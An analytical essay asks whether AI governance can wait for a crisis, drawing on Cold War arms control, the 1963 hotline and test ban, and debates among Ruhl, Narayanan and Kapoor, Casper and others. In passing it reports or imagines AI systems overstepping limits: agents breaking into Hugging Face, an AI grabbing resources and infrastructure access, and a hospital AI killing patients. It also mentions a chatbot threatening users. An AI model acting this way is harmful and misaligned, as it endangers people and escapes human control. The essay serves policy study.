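# Learning from crises in Cold War arms control and in AI development

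## The claim and the terms it rests on

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union competed in nuclear weapons while slowly building a set of agreements that restrained the competition. In October 1962 they came close to war in a thirteen-day confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye (2012), in *The Cuban missile crisis at 50*, considers it probably the closest the world has come to a major nuclear war. In 1963 the two governments set up the hotline, a direct communications line between their capitals, and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The first limits on strategic arms, the long-range weapons with which each could strike the other's homeland, came in 1972.

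AI develops faster than Cold War arms control did. A company that releases the world's most capable AI model can expect a rival to overtake it, or can replace the model itself, within weeks or months. Ten years passed between the Cuban missile crisis and the first limits on strategic nuclear weapons, and the general public has had chatbots such as ChatGPT for less than half that time. People who work on AI policy commonly worry that if governments learn to restrain a dangerous technology only after it has frightened them, and then take years to do it, the lesson may come too late to be useful.

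### The argument in four premises

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), an essay that the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger wrote with a co-author for *Foreign Affairs*, contains most of this argument. Arms control developed over decades, the essay runs, while AI advances "at a speed that makes lengthy negotiations impossible", so restraints have to come before each society builds AI into its security structure. The essay explains nuclear restraint mainly by interests that the two rivals found they shared. The more usual version gives fear a larger part. Put together, the argument has four premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

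1. Cold War restraint came largely from frightening events.
2. That restraint took years to decades to build.
3. AI capabilities change much faster than that.
4. So restraint on AI that waits for a crisis may come too late.

Premise 1 is a causal claim, so testing it means asking what the Cold War crises brought about. In *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*, Miller and Arbatov state the common view that the crises, near-misses and other dangers of the early Cold War spurred the later efforts at restraint. The order of events fits this view but is not enough to establish cause. In *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World*, a question-and-answer piece from IGCC, a research institute of the University of California, a scholar who compared the aftermath of past nuclear crises reports that arms control followed some of them and not others. Where it did follow, the evidence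 pointed to leaders who had already believed in arms control, including President Kennedy. On that reading, a crisis may help a leader who already wants an agreement but does little to persuade one who does not. Nye (2011), in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, takes a position between these two. He thinks that large organisations often learn from crises, and that Kennedy and the Soviet leader Khrushchev both drew lessons about cooperation from theirs, but adds that rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can also learn the value of cooperation.

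Premise 2 concerns how long restraint took, which depends on when one starts counting. Krepon (2021), a co-founder of the Stimson Center, counts ten months from the missile crisis to the agreement on atmospheric tests. The EastWest Institute's *Controlling Cyber Conflict* counts about two decades from the start of the nuclear era to the first cooperative agreements. Krepon also counts three decades from the beginnings of arms control under Kennedy to what he regards as the conditions for lasting nuclear peace. These figures can all be right, but the difference matters for AI because a government that can act within ten months of a scare is far better placed than one that needs thirty years. The ten-month agreement was also narrow, since both sides went on testing underground, as Krepon notes. A reading of the historical record therefore has to consider both how fast each crisis led to an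 agreement and how much that agreement restrained the parties.

Premise 3 compares the speed of a technology with the speed of diplomacy. Estimating how much time AI progress leaves for negotiation requires both measurements of that progress and forecasts. Kissinger's 2023 essay relied on a forecast by some experts that machines were likely to begin setting their own objectives within five years, and it called for restraints before then. A reader who doubts this forecast can still accept that AI outpaces treaties, but has less reason to think the deadline is near.

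Premise 4 assumes that the crisis comes late, when little time remains, and that governments have prepared nothing useful by then. The other three premises do not establish these assumptions. Two questions bear on them. The first is whether near-misses change policy. If they do, governments can learn from a small scare what they would learn from a large one, without waiting for the large one. The second is which tools work when governments agree on them in advance, since they would not have to negotiate those tools during the crisis.

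### Events, agreements and machines

Several of the words in this argument have a looser meaning in ordinary speech than the argument can bear.

A *near-miss* is an event that could have caused a disaster but caused little or none of the possible harm. A *crisis* is a confrontation or accident in which leaders believe that disaster is possible soon and must decide under time pressure. Only a crisis requires leaders to perceive the danger. If a warning system reports missiles that do not exist, and a duty officer finds the error before anyone wakes the president, that is a near-miss but not a crisis. The Cuban Missile Crisis was both, because disaster was possible and the leaders knew it. Policymakers may never feel the danger of a near-miss, or even hear of it, which is one reason to doubt that people learn as much from near-misses as from crises.

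*Arms control* means agreements that limit the testing, number, type or use of weapons, such as the ban on atmospheric tests and the strategic limits of 1972. A *confidence-building measure* lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side may build. The best-known example is the hotline. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) gives other examples, such as inviting foreign observers to a military exercise that might otherwise look like preparation for an attack, or agreeing on how rival navies should behave when they meet at sea. The paper is the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI held with a security laboratory at Berkeley.

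Shoker and colleagues think such measures suit AI because the technology changes quickly. A confidence-building measure is often voluntary and can involve few parties. Governments can alter it over time, or start with something small and let it grow into a formal rule. The drawback of this flexibility is that they can also discard the measure easily, as noted in the same proceedings. The workshop's proposals for AI included crisis hotlines and sharing information about incidents. An *incident channel* combines the two. It is an agreed line and procedure for one government to tell another about a serious AI incident.

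*Verification* is the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement. The line between verification and confidence-building is not sharp, and Shoker and colleagues count on-site monitoring of technology among the confidence-building measures. A site visit that merely reassures a neighbour builds confidence, but the same visit is verification if it checks a promise to the neighbour about what the site may contain. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that can be counted, and *The Path to AI Arms Control* observes that constraints emerged where it was feasible to verify what the adversary was doing. AI is digital, and outsiders have trouble seeing where and how it is deployed. This is an obstacle to limits on AI but not to a hotline, which is useful without inspection.

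A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Shoker and colleagues instead use the term *foundation model*, which describes how a system is made: developers train it on vast amounts of data so that it can serve many different tasks. A model that is both will stop being a frontier model once enough better ones appear, though it will always be a foundation model. This makes agreements harder to draft, because a rule that names today's frontier models will soon cover the wrong systems.

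*Automated AI research* means that AI systems do the work of AI researchers, such as proposing ideas, writing code and running experiments, with little or no human help. The better AI this produces could then do the next round of research faster. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI systems go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Researchers' guesses about its length range from months or less to many years. If governments met their first AI crisis early in a ten-year takeoff, they would have about as much time left as passed between the Cuban crisis and the first strategic limits. In a takeoff of a few months, they would have less time than passed between the Cuban crisis and the test ban.

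The *window for agreement* is the time between the event that makes leaders take a danger seriously and the point after which an agreement could no longer prevent the harm. Premise 4 is that the window for AI may be shorter than the time governments need to reach an agreement.

### What it means for a state to learn

It is not obvious that states, like people, can learn. In his 2011 article, Nye offers a working definition in which international learning occurs when new knowledge gradually changes what governments take their national interests to be, and new policies follow. A change of policy alone would not be enough, because a government may sign a treaty when it is short of money or an election is near, without having learned anything about the danger.

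Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, distinguishes simple learning, in which a government finds new means to an old goal, from complex learning, in which the goals themselves change. Most of the later literature uses this distinction. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, notes the parallel with what the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön call single-loop and double-loop learning. Nye looked at five areas of the superpowers' nuclear learning (the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of the forces meant to deter) and found that the degree of learning differed among them.

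The invention of permissive action links, electronic locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working without the right code, is an example of simple learning. Worry about accidental or unauthorised launches led to better means of control, but the goal was still a force that deters the enemy and obeys its own government.

The usual candidate for complex learning is the acceptance of mutual vulnerability. Both governments had wanted to escape a condition in which either could destroy the other. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, they agreed to limit their missile defences and so remain open to each other's retaliation. If they meant to accept this vulnerability, their goal had changed from escaping the danger to keeping it mutual and therefore stable. Kissinger, who helped to make the treaty, presents the shift in his 2023 essay as a fundamental rethinking of the relationship. Krepon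 describes Nixon and Kissinger as deeply ambivalent about the treaty but without an alternative, because the defences did not work well enough, Congress was divided over them, and the Pentagon preferred to spend the money on offensive weapons. The treaty's text is consistent with both Kissinger's account, in which the shift was complex learning, and Krepon's, in which it looks more like giving in to circumstances.

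Weil (2011), in *Back from the Brink*, an undergraduate thesis on Khrushchev's foreign policy, calls the lesser change adaptation: leaders see that a policy is failing and alter their tactics, but keep their underlying beliefs. Historians can't observe beliefs directly, so they have to infer them from conduct and archival records. Weil also sets out the psychological theory behind premise 1. Leaders rely on settled beliefs to cope with a confusing world and do not revise them for ordinary setbacks, so it takes a *formative event*, a war or a grave crisis, to make them reconsider. If that theory is right, complex learning is the kind most likely to need a crisis, while governments could adopt new procedures and equipment without one.

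Learning also doesn't have to be correct. *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia* (Khan and Jacobs, 2014) studies India and Pakistan after both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. It found that the two governments drew different and exaggerated lessons from their military standoff in 2001 and 2002. India concluded that a long mobilisation could force changes in Pakistani policy, while Pakistan concluded that its own mobilisation and its nuclear weapons had deterred India. Each therefore had reason to behave more boldly the next time. Khan and Jacobs add that some observers thought confrontations in the region came too close together for adequate learning. The case involves nuclear weapons and only two countries, so it applies to AI loosely at best. But it does show that two sides can learn different lessons from the same crisis, and that they can have too little time to absorb them.

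Another question is who has learned. When a president who has been through a crisis leaves office, the successor has only read about it. What one leader learns is lost unless an institution preserves it in standing procedures, trained staff and equipment that someone has a duty to test. Khan and Jacobs identify standard operating procedures as one of the ways an individual's learning becomes the organisation's. Levy gives this process more weight than Ernst Haas and Matthew Evangelista do in their accounts of learning. Nye notes that even within one government, different parts learn different lessons at different paces.

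The difficulty is greater in AI because much of the experience lies outside government. States led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies lead the development of AI, and the engineers who see a model misbehave work for a firm with competitors. That firm has to retain the lesson from an incident through changes of staff and strategy, and the lesson has to reach officials who can act on it, before the firm or the officials can bring it to another government.

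## Three views on whether AI policy can wait for a crisis

People who agree that an AI crisis could leave little time for diplomacy still disagree about what governments should do beforehand. Some want governments to set up lines of communication and procedures early, because nobody will have time to do so during the emergency. Others expect AI to change society slowly enough that governments can correct their policies as incidents happen. A third group doubts that the United States and China can agree on much in advance while they distrust each other, and some in this group think the country in the lead would be unwise to try.

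### Having the tools ready beforehand

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, accepts all four premises of the argument. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline only after learning in the Cuban crisis that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow, and he thinks it would be too dangerous for Washington and Beijing to learn this the same way. He imagines two emergencies. In one, an American autonomous system loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military needs to tell the Chinese military that whatever the system is doing is unintended. In the other, China learns that a civilian AI in a third country has begun accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. The two governments might then have only minutes to work together, which would not be enough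 time to negotiate a procedure as well.

Ruhl also thinks a hotline is politically feasible. It avoids the subjects the two governments are least likely to agree on, such as American export controls on advanced chips. It also has some support on both sides. A US national commission on AI proposed an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has pointed to the same precedent.

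Crisis lines are useful only if someone answers them, and Ruhl concedes that Beijing has a history of ignoring them, including in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. He sees this as a reason to work harder on them, so that the two countries develop the habit of crisis communication that the superpowers learned from the Cuban missile crisis. But the comparison complicates his argument, because if the habit came from the crisis, governments that install a line before any crisis will have the equipment but not the habit of using it.

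Regular meetings might supply it. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal by Godek and Elmgren from the research institute IAPS, recommends a standing body in which American and Chinese officials would agree on what counts as an AI incident, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren model it on an existing agreement under which the two militaries consult about safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in it. After a few years of these meetings, officials would at least know whom to call.

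Other people who favour early preparation are more concerned with the public and the AI companies than with diplomats. In AI safety circles, a *warning shot* is a small disaster that alerts the world to a larger danger, and some campaigners for a pause in AI development object to colleagues who say they are hoping for one. They find this hope callous and think it misunderstands how events persuade people. Suppose an AI that controls hospital equipment kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has calculated that their deaths would minimise cost and suffering. The news would come from one hospital at a time, and people would at first blame a power cut, a bad software update or sabotage. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Those who recognised what had happened would mostly be people who already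 understood that an AI might do such a thing. Someone therefore has to explain the risk to the public beforehand, and people who count on a warning shot tend to put that off.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument about developers in *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that NASA could learn from the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967 because its engineers understood every component of the spacecraft. The engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. Of the seven spacecraft that NASA later sent to land on the moon, six landed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad and did not know that mercury was the poison. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains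 it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what inside the model produced it.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that any AI disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a system much weaker than the ones they fear most. AI companies could then cite the disaster as a reason to build a better model. Large shocks also do not reliably lead to the obvious remedy. Before COVID, biosecurity experts had warned about laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous. Scientists could not agree afterwards on whether a laboratory leak had started the pandemic. As of August 2025 the riskiest work continued largely unhindered around the world, even though the possibility of a leak might seem reason enough to ban it. The United States, they note, did seem inclined to stop funding it. By contrast, American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks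 of 11 September 2001 to do so, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks.

Two cases chosen to make a point do not establish a pattern, but they agree with the IGCC piece's finding that arms control followed a nuclear crisis when leaders already believed in arms control. People who hold this view accept that restraint may come too late, but many of them doubt the simple form of premise 1, in which a frightening event is enough to bring about restraint. They also differ widely on what should be ready before a crisis. Ruhl wants a communications line, which two governments could set up while both continue to build AI, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want frontier development to stop.

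### Learning as incidents come

Two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reject the comparison of speeds in premise 3. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but adoption is gradual because firms have to reorganise their work, and testing and regulation slow it further where errors are dangerous. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. More recently, a tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in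 its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly when people use it, so the rapid advance of AI methods, which they accept, is the wrong thing to measure. If so, regulators will see the harm appear bit by bit and can respond each time. For example, after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading probably contributed, markets adopted circuit breakers that halt trading. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, its more cautious competitor.

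Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to build *resilience*, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and keep functioning, and much of that work comes before any harm occurs. Their proposals include early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and more international cooperation. They object to *nonproliferation*, meaning limits on who may have powerful AI, such as licences to build it or a ban on models that anyone can download. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would fit their programme reasonably well.

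Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay, which limits how far it applies to the comparison with the Cold War. For accidents with civilian AI, they prefer the analogy of nuclear power, where the damage falls mostly on the country that was careless and gives it a reason to regulate. That may be right about hospitals and cars, but it does not cover the malfunctioning military system in Ruhl's first emergency.

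The journalist Derek Thompson has pressed Kapoor and Narayanan on the civilian side too, asking in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI really is normal. He accepted their account of its slow effect on jobs but thought its risks might justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies can sell. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, again for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), that they had never relied on slow adoption to protect anyone from deliberate misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. Against misuse, they rely on defenders. They point out that programs that find software vulnerabilities far faster than any person have been freely available for years and became core tools of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own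 systems. They concede that earlier transitions of this kind were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk in this one.

They also concede that governments have done little to build the resilience on which their argument depends. In a set of slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." The reply to Thompson is less reassuring. Even on transparency and auditing, where most camps agree, Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete action from the US federal government, which they blame on a general decline in its ability to make and carry out policy. That decline will also make it hard for the government to learn from incidents.

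The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the argument's premises that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its progress. The historical analogies also miss the gap between building a model and its wider adoption. A developer can use its own model the day training finishes, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, so in that case the harm came before ordinary commercial use.

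Even so, that incident can also be used to argue for learning by experience. The Foundation for American Innovation's commentary *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) does this by comparing it to the Morris worm. In November 1988, a program written by Cornell student Robert Morris spread out of control and disabled some 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. The damage was modest and the cause was soon clear. CERT, an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, was officially announced five weeks later and began with four part-time workers. A minor accident had led to a useful institution within weeks. However, connecting such teams across the world took until about 2005, and the commentary ends with a warning that technology is changing too fast to take two decades this time.

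### How much evidence a rule needs

Governments that want to learn from incidents have to decide how much they need to know before they act. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by seventeen academics including Narayanan, argued that the more a policy commits a government, the stronger the evidence of the risk should be. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill, that year, he similarly said he wanted an approach based on empirical evidence.

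Critics sometimes underrate the case for this standard. Insurers can estimate the probability of a car accident from records of many similar accidents, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. A licensing law based on one of these estimates restricts people who can reasonably reject that estimate. Such a law may also cause harm if it leaves powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, because a single failure would then affect everyone who relies on them.

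Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a government that waits for evidence will get a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Gradual harms are harder to study than a model's test answers, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings. Researchers also depend heavily on the industry they study. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen academics had company affiliations that were not disclosed in their article.

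Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing information at low cost. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures and incident reporting.

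Casper and colleagues also liken the demand for more evidence on AI to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. The comparison shows how people can abuse the demand, but not that anyone is abusing it here. Their argument for process rules is stronger, and the two sides nearly agree on those. Narayanan and Kapoor also support "evidence-seeking policies" and list incident reporting among the measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be. The two sides disagree mainly over binding limits on development before serious harm has occurred, and even there Casper and colleagues do not claim that ignorance justifies any particular limit.

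The dispute over domestic rules affects what governments can tell each other. Casper and colleagues surveyed seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that five, including the United States and China, imposed no duty to report AI incidents. A government that does not hear of an incident from its companies cannot notify anyone else. Requiring companies to report would therefore help both people who want to learn from incidents and people who want a hotline.

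### Agreements between rivals who distrust each other

Sceptics of early agreement can accept all four premises and still reject the advice usually drawn from them. Waiting for a crisis may mean that restraint comes too late, but two governments that distrust each other may be unable to agree on restraint any sooner.

Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council now at the Council on Foreign Relations, takes roughly this position. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at a summit to keep talking about advanced AI and to set up a channel for incidents. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, McGuire thinks these limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. In his account the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China would therefore see a limit on development as an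 attempt to make the American lead permanent, while the United States would see it as a chance for China to close the gap. Each would also suspect the other of cheating. Inspections might settle that suspicion but would expose secrets both want to keep. The likely result is either no agreement or one so vague that neither side has to change anything.

An agreement could also be worse than none. If only one side kept it, that side would fall behind and might not notice for some time. A government that relies on a hotline may take risks it would otherwise avoid, and then find that nobody answers. Ruhl's admission about the balloon supports the sceptics' case, since Beijing had crisis lines and did not use them.

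Some opponents of restraint focus on how much there is to gain from leading in AI. According to VOA, Trump has made it clear that he does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, likewise holds that the United States and the wider West must keep control of AI's direction because AI is unlike earlier technologies. Yudkowsky and Soares also think AI may be uniquely powerful, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. If whoever develops powerful AI first can shape what follows, even a short pause could sacrifice a major advantage.

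One reply is that nobody knows how large the lead is or how long it will last. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that experts disagree even about present capabilities, some research is secret, and new methods reduce the need for computing power. It argues that this uncertainty makes betting on dominance dangerous and should push rivals towards cooperation. It might, but a government unsure of its lead may equally decide to speed up. RAND, a US research organisation, gives a reason to manage large-scale AI risk that a committed competitor could accept. It treats managing that risk as one of five races that make up national competition, because accidents and misuse reduce what a country gains from AI.

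The value of a lead also depends on how quickly others can copy it. Kapoor and Narayanan think rival states can match frontier capabilities within months. If they are right, a country that slows down risks an advantage it would soon have lost anyway. Someone who expects a very short takeoff will answer that even a lead of a few months could be decisive.

The sceptics' case is stronger against limits on development than against exchanges of information. Even McGuire says dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and could serve as a confidence-building measure. Godek and Elmgren also want a narrow agenda, so his position is closer to theirs than their different tones suggest. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy whom VOA also interviewed, thinks an incident channel could remain useful when tensions rise if it protects sensitive information.

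### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to four matters of fact.

The question of what the Cold War crises caused is hardest for people who want policy tools ready early. If fear after the Cuban missile crisis produced the hotline and the test ban, they are asking two governments to do calmly what the superpowers did only after a fright. But if Kennedy and Khrushchev already wanted such agreements and the crisis only gave them an opportunity, leaders who want an agreement now need not wait for another crisis. The sceptics would find more support in a record where agreements came only once neither side expected to win the race.

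All three views depend on an estimate of how much time there is. A government with decades to spare can adopt a bad policy, see it fail and try again, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but one with a year or two will have to rely mostly on what already exists. The argument that restraint gives up a lead depends on the same estimate, because a lead of a few months is decisive only if events move very fast.

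Neither of the favourite examples, the Morris worm and the COVID pandemic, settles whether people learn from near-misses. The Morris worm did little lasting damage, specialists quickly agreed on its cause, and no powerful group had much reason to deny it. Scientists never settled the origin of the COVID pandemic, and the dispute became political. AI incidents could resemble either, and the companies that hold most of the evidence about them also have a commercial interest in how others interpret it.

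Ruhl's evidence on whether hotlines work without prior trust is mixed. In 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly used a military line to assure his counterpart that none was coming. During the balloon dispute in 2023, Beijing ignored the lines. The effect of hotlines is hard to judge because most such calls remain secret and nobody can observe how the same crisis would have gone without one.

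## How the Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline and the test ban

The Cuban missile crisis ended on 28 October 1962, when Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles. American and Soviet diplomats signed the hotline agreement 235 days later, on 20 June 1963. The test ban followed on 5 August, 281 days after the crisis ended, which is slightly less than the ten months Krepon gives.

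These intervals are the best evidence that a scare can produce restraint quickly, but they are a little misleading because work on both agreements began before the crisis. By October 1962, governments had argued about a test ban for more than seven years, and the United States had formally proposed a direct communications link six months earlier. Judging what the crisis caused requires knowing how far these plans had already come and what changed afterwards.

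### The test-ban talks of 1955 to 1962

People wanted nuclear tests stopped mainly because they feared fallout, the radioactive dust that open-air explosions scatter, rather than sudden war. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen device at Bikini, in the Pacific, that exploded with almost twice the expected power. The fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the Soviet Union first proposed an end to testing in May 1955, as part of a much larger disarmament plan.

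The two sides disagreed about verification from the start. Premier Bulganin wrote to President Eisenhower in 1956 that other countries would detect any nuclear explosion, so no government could cheat in secret. Eisenhower did not believe this was true of a country as large as the Soviet Union. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries, including both superpowers, met in Geneva to study how a ban could be verified. This Conference of Experts concluded that a network of about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified US documents with commentary. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor called for an inspection.

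The report was encouraging enough for Eisenhower to offer a one-year halt in testing. Formal talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and from early November none of the three tested for almost three years. By the spring of 1960 they had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend for a time. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension, and hoped to do so at a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, which ended the chance of an agreement in Paris.

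In 1961 the two powers confronted each other over West Berlin, which the Western allies held deep inside East Germany. Kennedy's government prepared militarily for a possible clash. Khrushchev, under pressure from his own military, resumed nuclear testing on 1 September, and Kennedy followed two weeks later. In late October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb. The two countries together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Because the Berlin crisis was followed by more testing, it is a counterexample to the idea that frightening events lead to restraint.

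On 27 August 1962, two months before the missile crisis ended, the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties. One would have banned all tests and required inspections. The other would have banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The Soviet Union quickly rejected both. The partial ban was essentially the treaty that all three governments signed a year later. Eisenhower had suggested an earlier version, a ban on atmospheric tests, in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had suggested one in September 1961.

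### Slow messages in October 1962

Kennedy and Khrushchev had no direct line during the missile crisis. They exchanged formal letters, which embassy staff had to translate, encode and telegraph. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The full text reached Washington about twelve hours after the letter was delivered to the American embassy in Moscow. Before Washington replied, a tougher message arrived demanding that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey.

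Kennedy's advisers now had to work out whether Khrushchev had changed his mind, whether colleagues had overruled him, and which of the two offers still stood. Khrushchev had broadcast the tougher message by radio, which was much faster than the telegraph but made its terms public. Openly trading away the missiles in Turkey would have looked like sacrificing an American ally. Kennedy therefore publicly accepted the terms of the first letter, while his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. Khrushchev accepted on 28 October, also by radio.

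Because messages were delayed, each leader responded to a position that the other might already have abandoned. Their way of avoiding the delays also turned private bargaining into public commitments. It is doubtful that faster communication could have averted the crisis altogether, though some White House advisers later thought so. The crisis arose because Khrushchev had sent the missiles to Cuba in secret, and he is unlikely to have used a hotline to disclose them. A direct line would have been most useful in the last two days, when both men wanted a way out and had trouble telling each other so.

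### The hotline

Several people had recommended a direct line before the Cuban missile crisis, including the economist Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, editor of the American magazine Parade. Governments had come to the idea through their work on preventing surprise attack. The official narrative published with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created the hotline traces this work to a Soviet proposal of 1954. In September 1961 Kennedy presented a disarmament programme to the United Nations that included a commission to study, among other risks, "failure of communication". The American draft treaty of 18 April 1962 proposed rapid and reliable communications between heads of government.

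The Soviet Union made a similar proposal on 16 July 1962, three months before the crisis. Both governments by then officially favoured better communications, but they had included the idea in plans for general and complete disarmament, which neither seriously expected to carry out soon. The Soviet Union would not separate the idea from the rest of its programme.

The crisis led the United States to propose measures for reducing the risk of war that governments could adopt together or one at a time. It presented them in a paper to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva on 12 December 1962, 45 days after the crisis ended. One of the measures was a communications link between capitals. Negotiators did not need to agree in advance on every situation in which the link might be used. The United States suggested only that leaders generally keep it for emergencies moving too fast for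 ordinary diplomacy. The United States and the Soviet Union finished the agreement in a little over six months.

The hotline was a pair of telegraph circuits with teleprinters at each end, not the red telephone of popular imagination. The main circuit was a cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried technical messages and served as a backup. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so each government sent the other four sets of terminals in its own alphabet, with a year's supply of spare parts. The agreement also covered encoding equipment, the delivery of keying tapes through the embassies, and the division of the rental costs. On the day of signing, Kennedy (1963) called the link "a limited but practical step forward". It began working on 30 August, and the two governments later used it in other crises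 and modernised it three times.

Diplomats spent far less time on the hotline than on the test ban, but the hotline was ready first, partly because it needed no inspection and revealed no secrets.

### Why the test ban left out underground tests

Kennedy and Khrushchev both said after the crisis that they wanted to end all nuclear testing, and they spent the next several months trying to agree on how to check a complete ban. Each side thought its own instruments could detect tests in the air, in space and under water from outside the other's territory. Underground explosions were harder to identify because, from a distance, they are detected mainly as tremors, which can resemble small earthquakes. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a once-secret history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gives this difficulty as the reason a complete ban was impossible in 1963. The American government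 wanted to send inspectors to the site of some unexplained tremors each year, but the Soviet government held that each country's own instruments were enough.

Officials under Eisenhower accepted that no inspection system would catch every violation, so they aimed for a risk of discovery high enough to deter cheating. In 1960 they settled on inspecting a fifth of the unidentified tremors above a certain strength, or about twenty a year, which implies about a hundred such tremors. If a government hid five tests among a hundred tremors and inspectors chose sites at random, twenty visits would give them about two chances in three of picking at least one test, while three visits would give them only about one in seven. Real inspectors would have done better, because they would have gone to the most suspicious places first. A difference of a few visits could therefore matter to someone who thought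 about inspection statistically.

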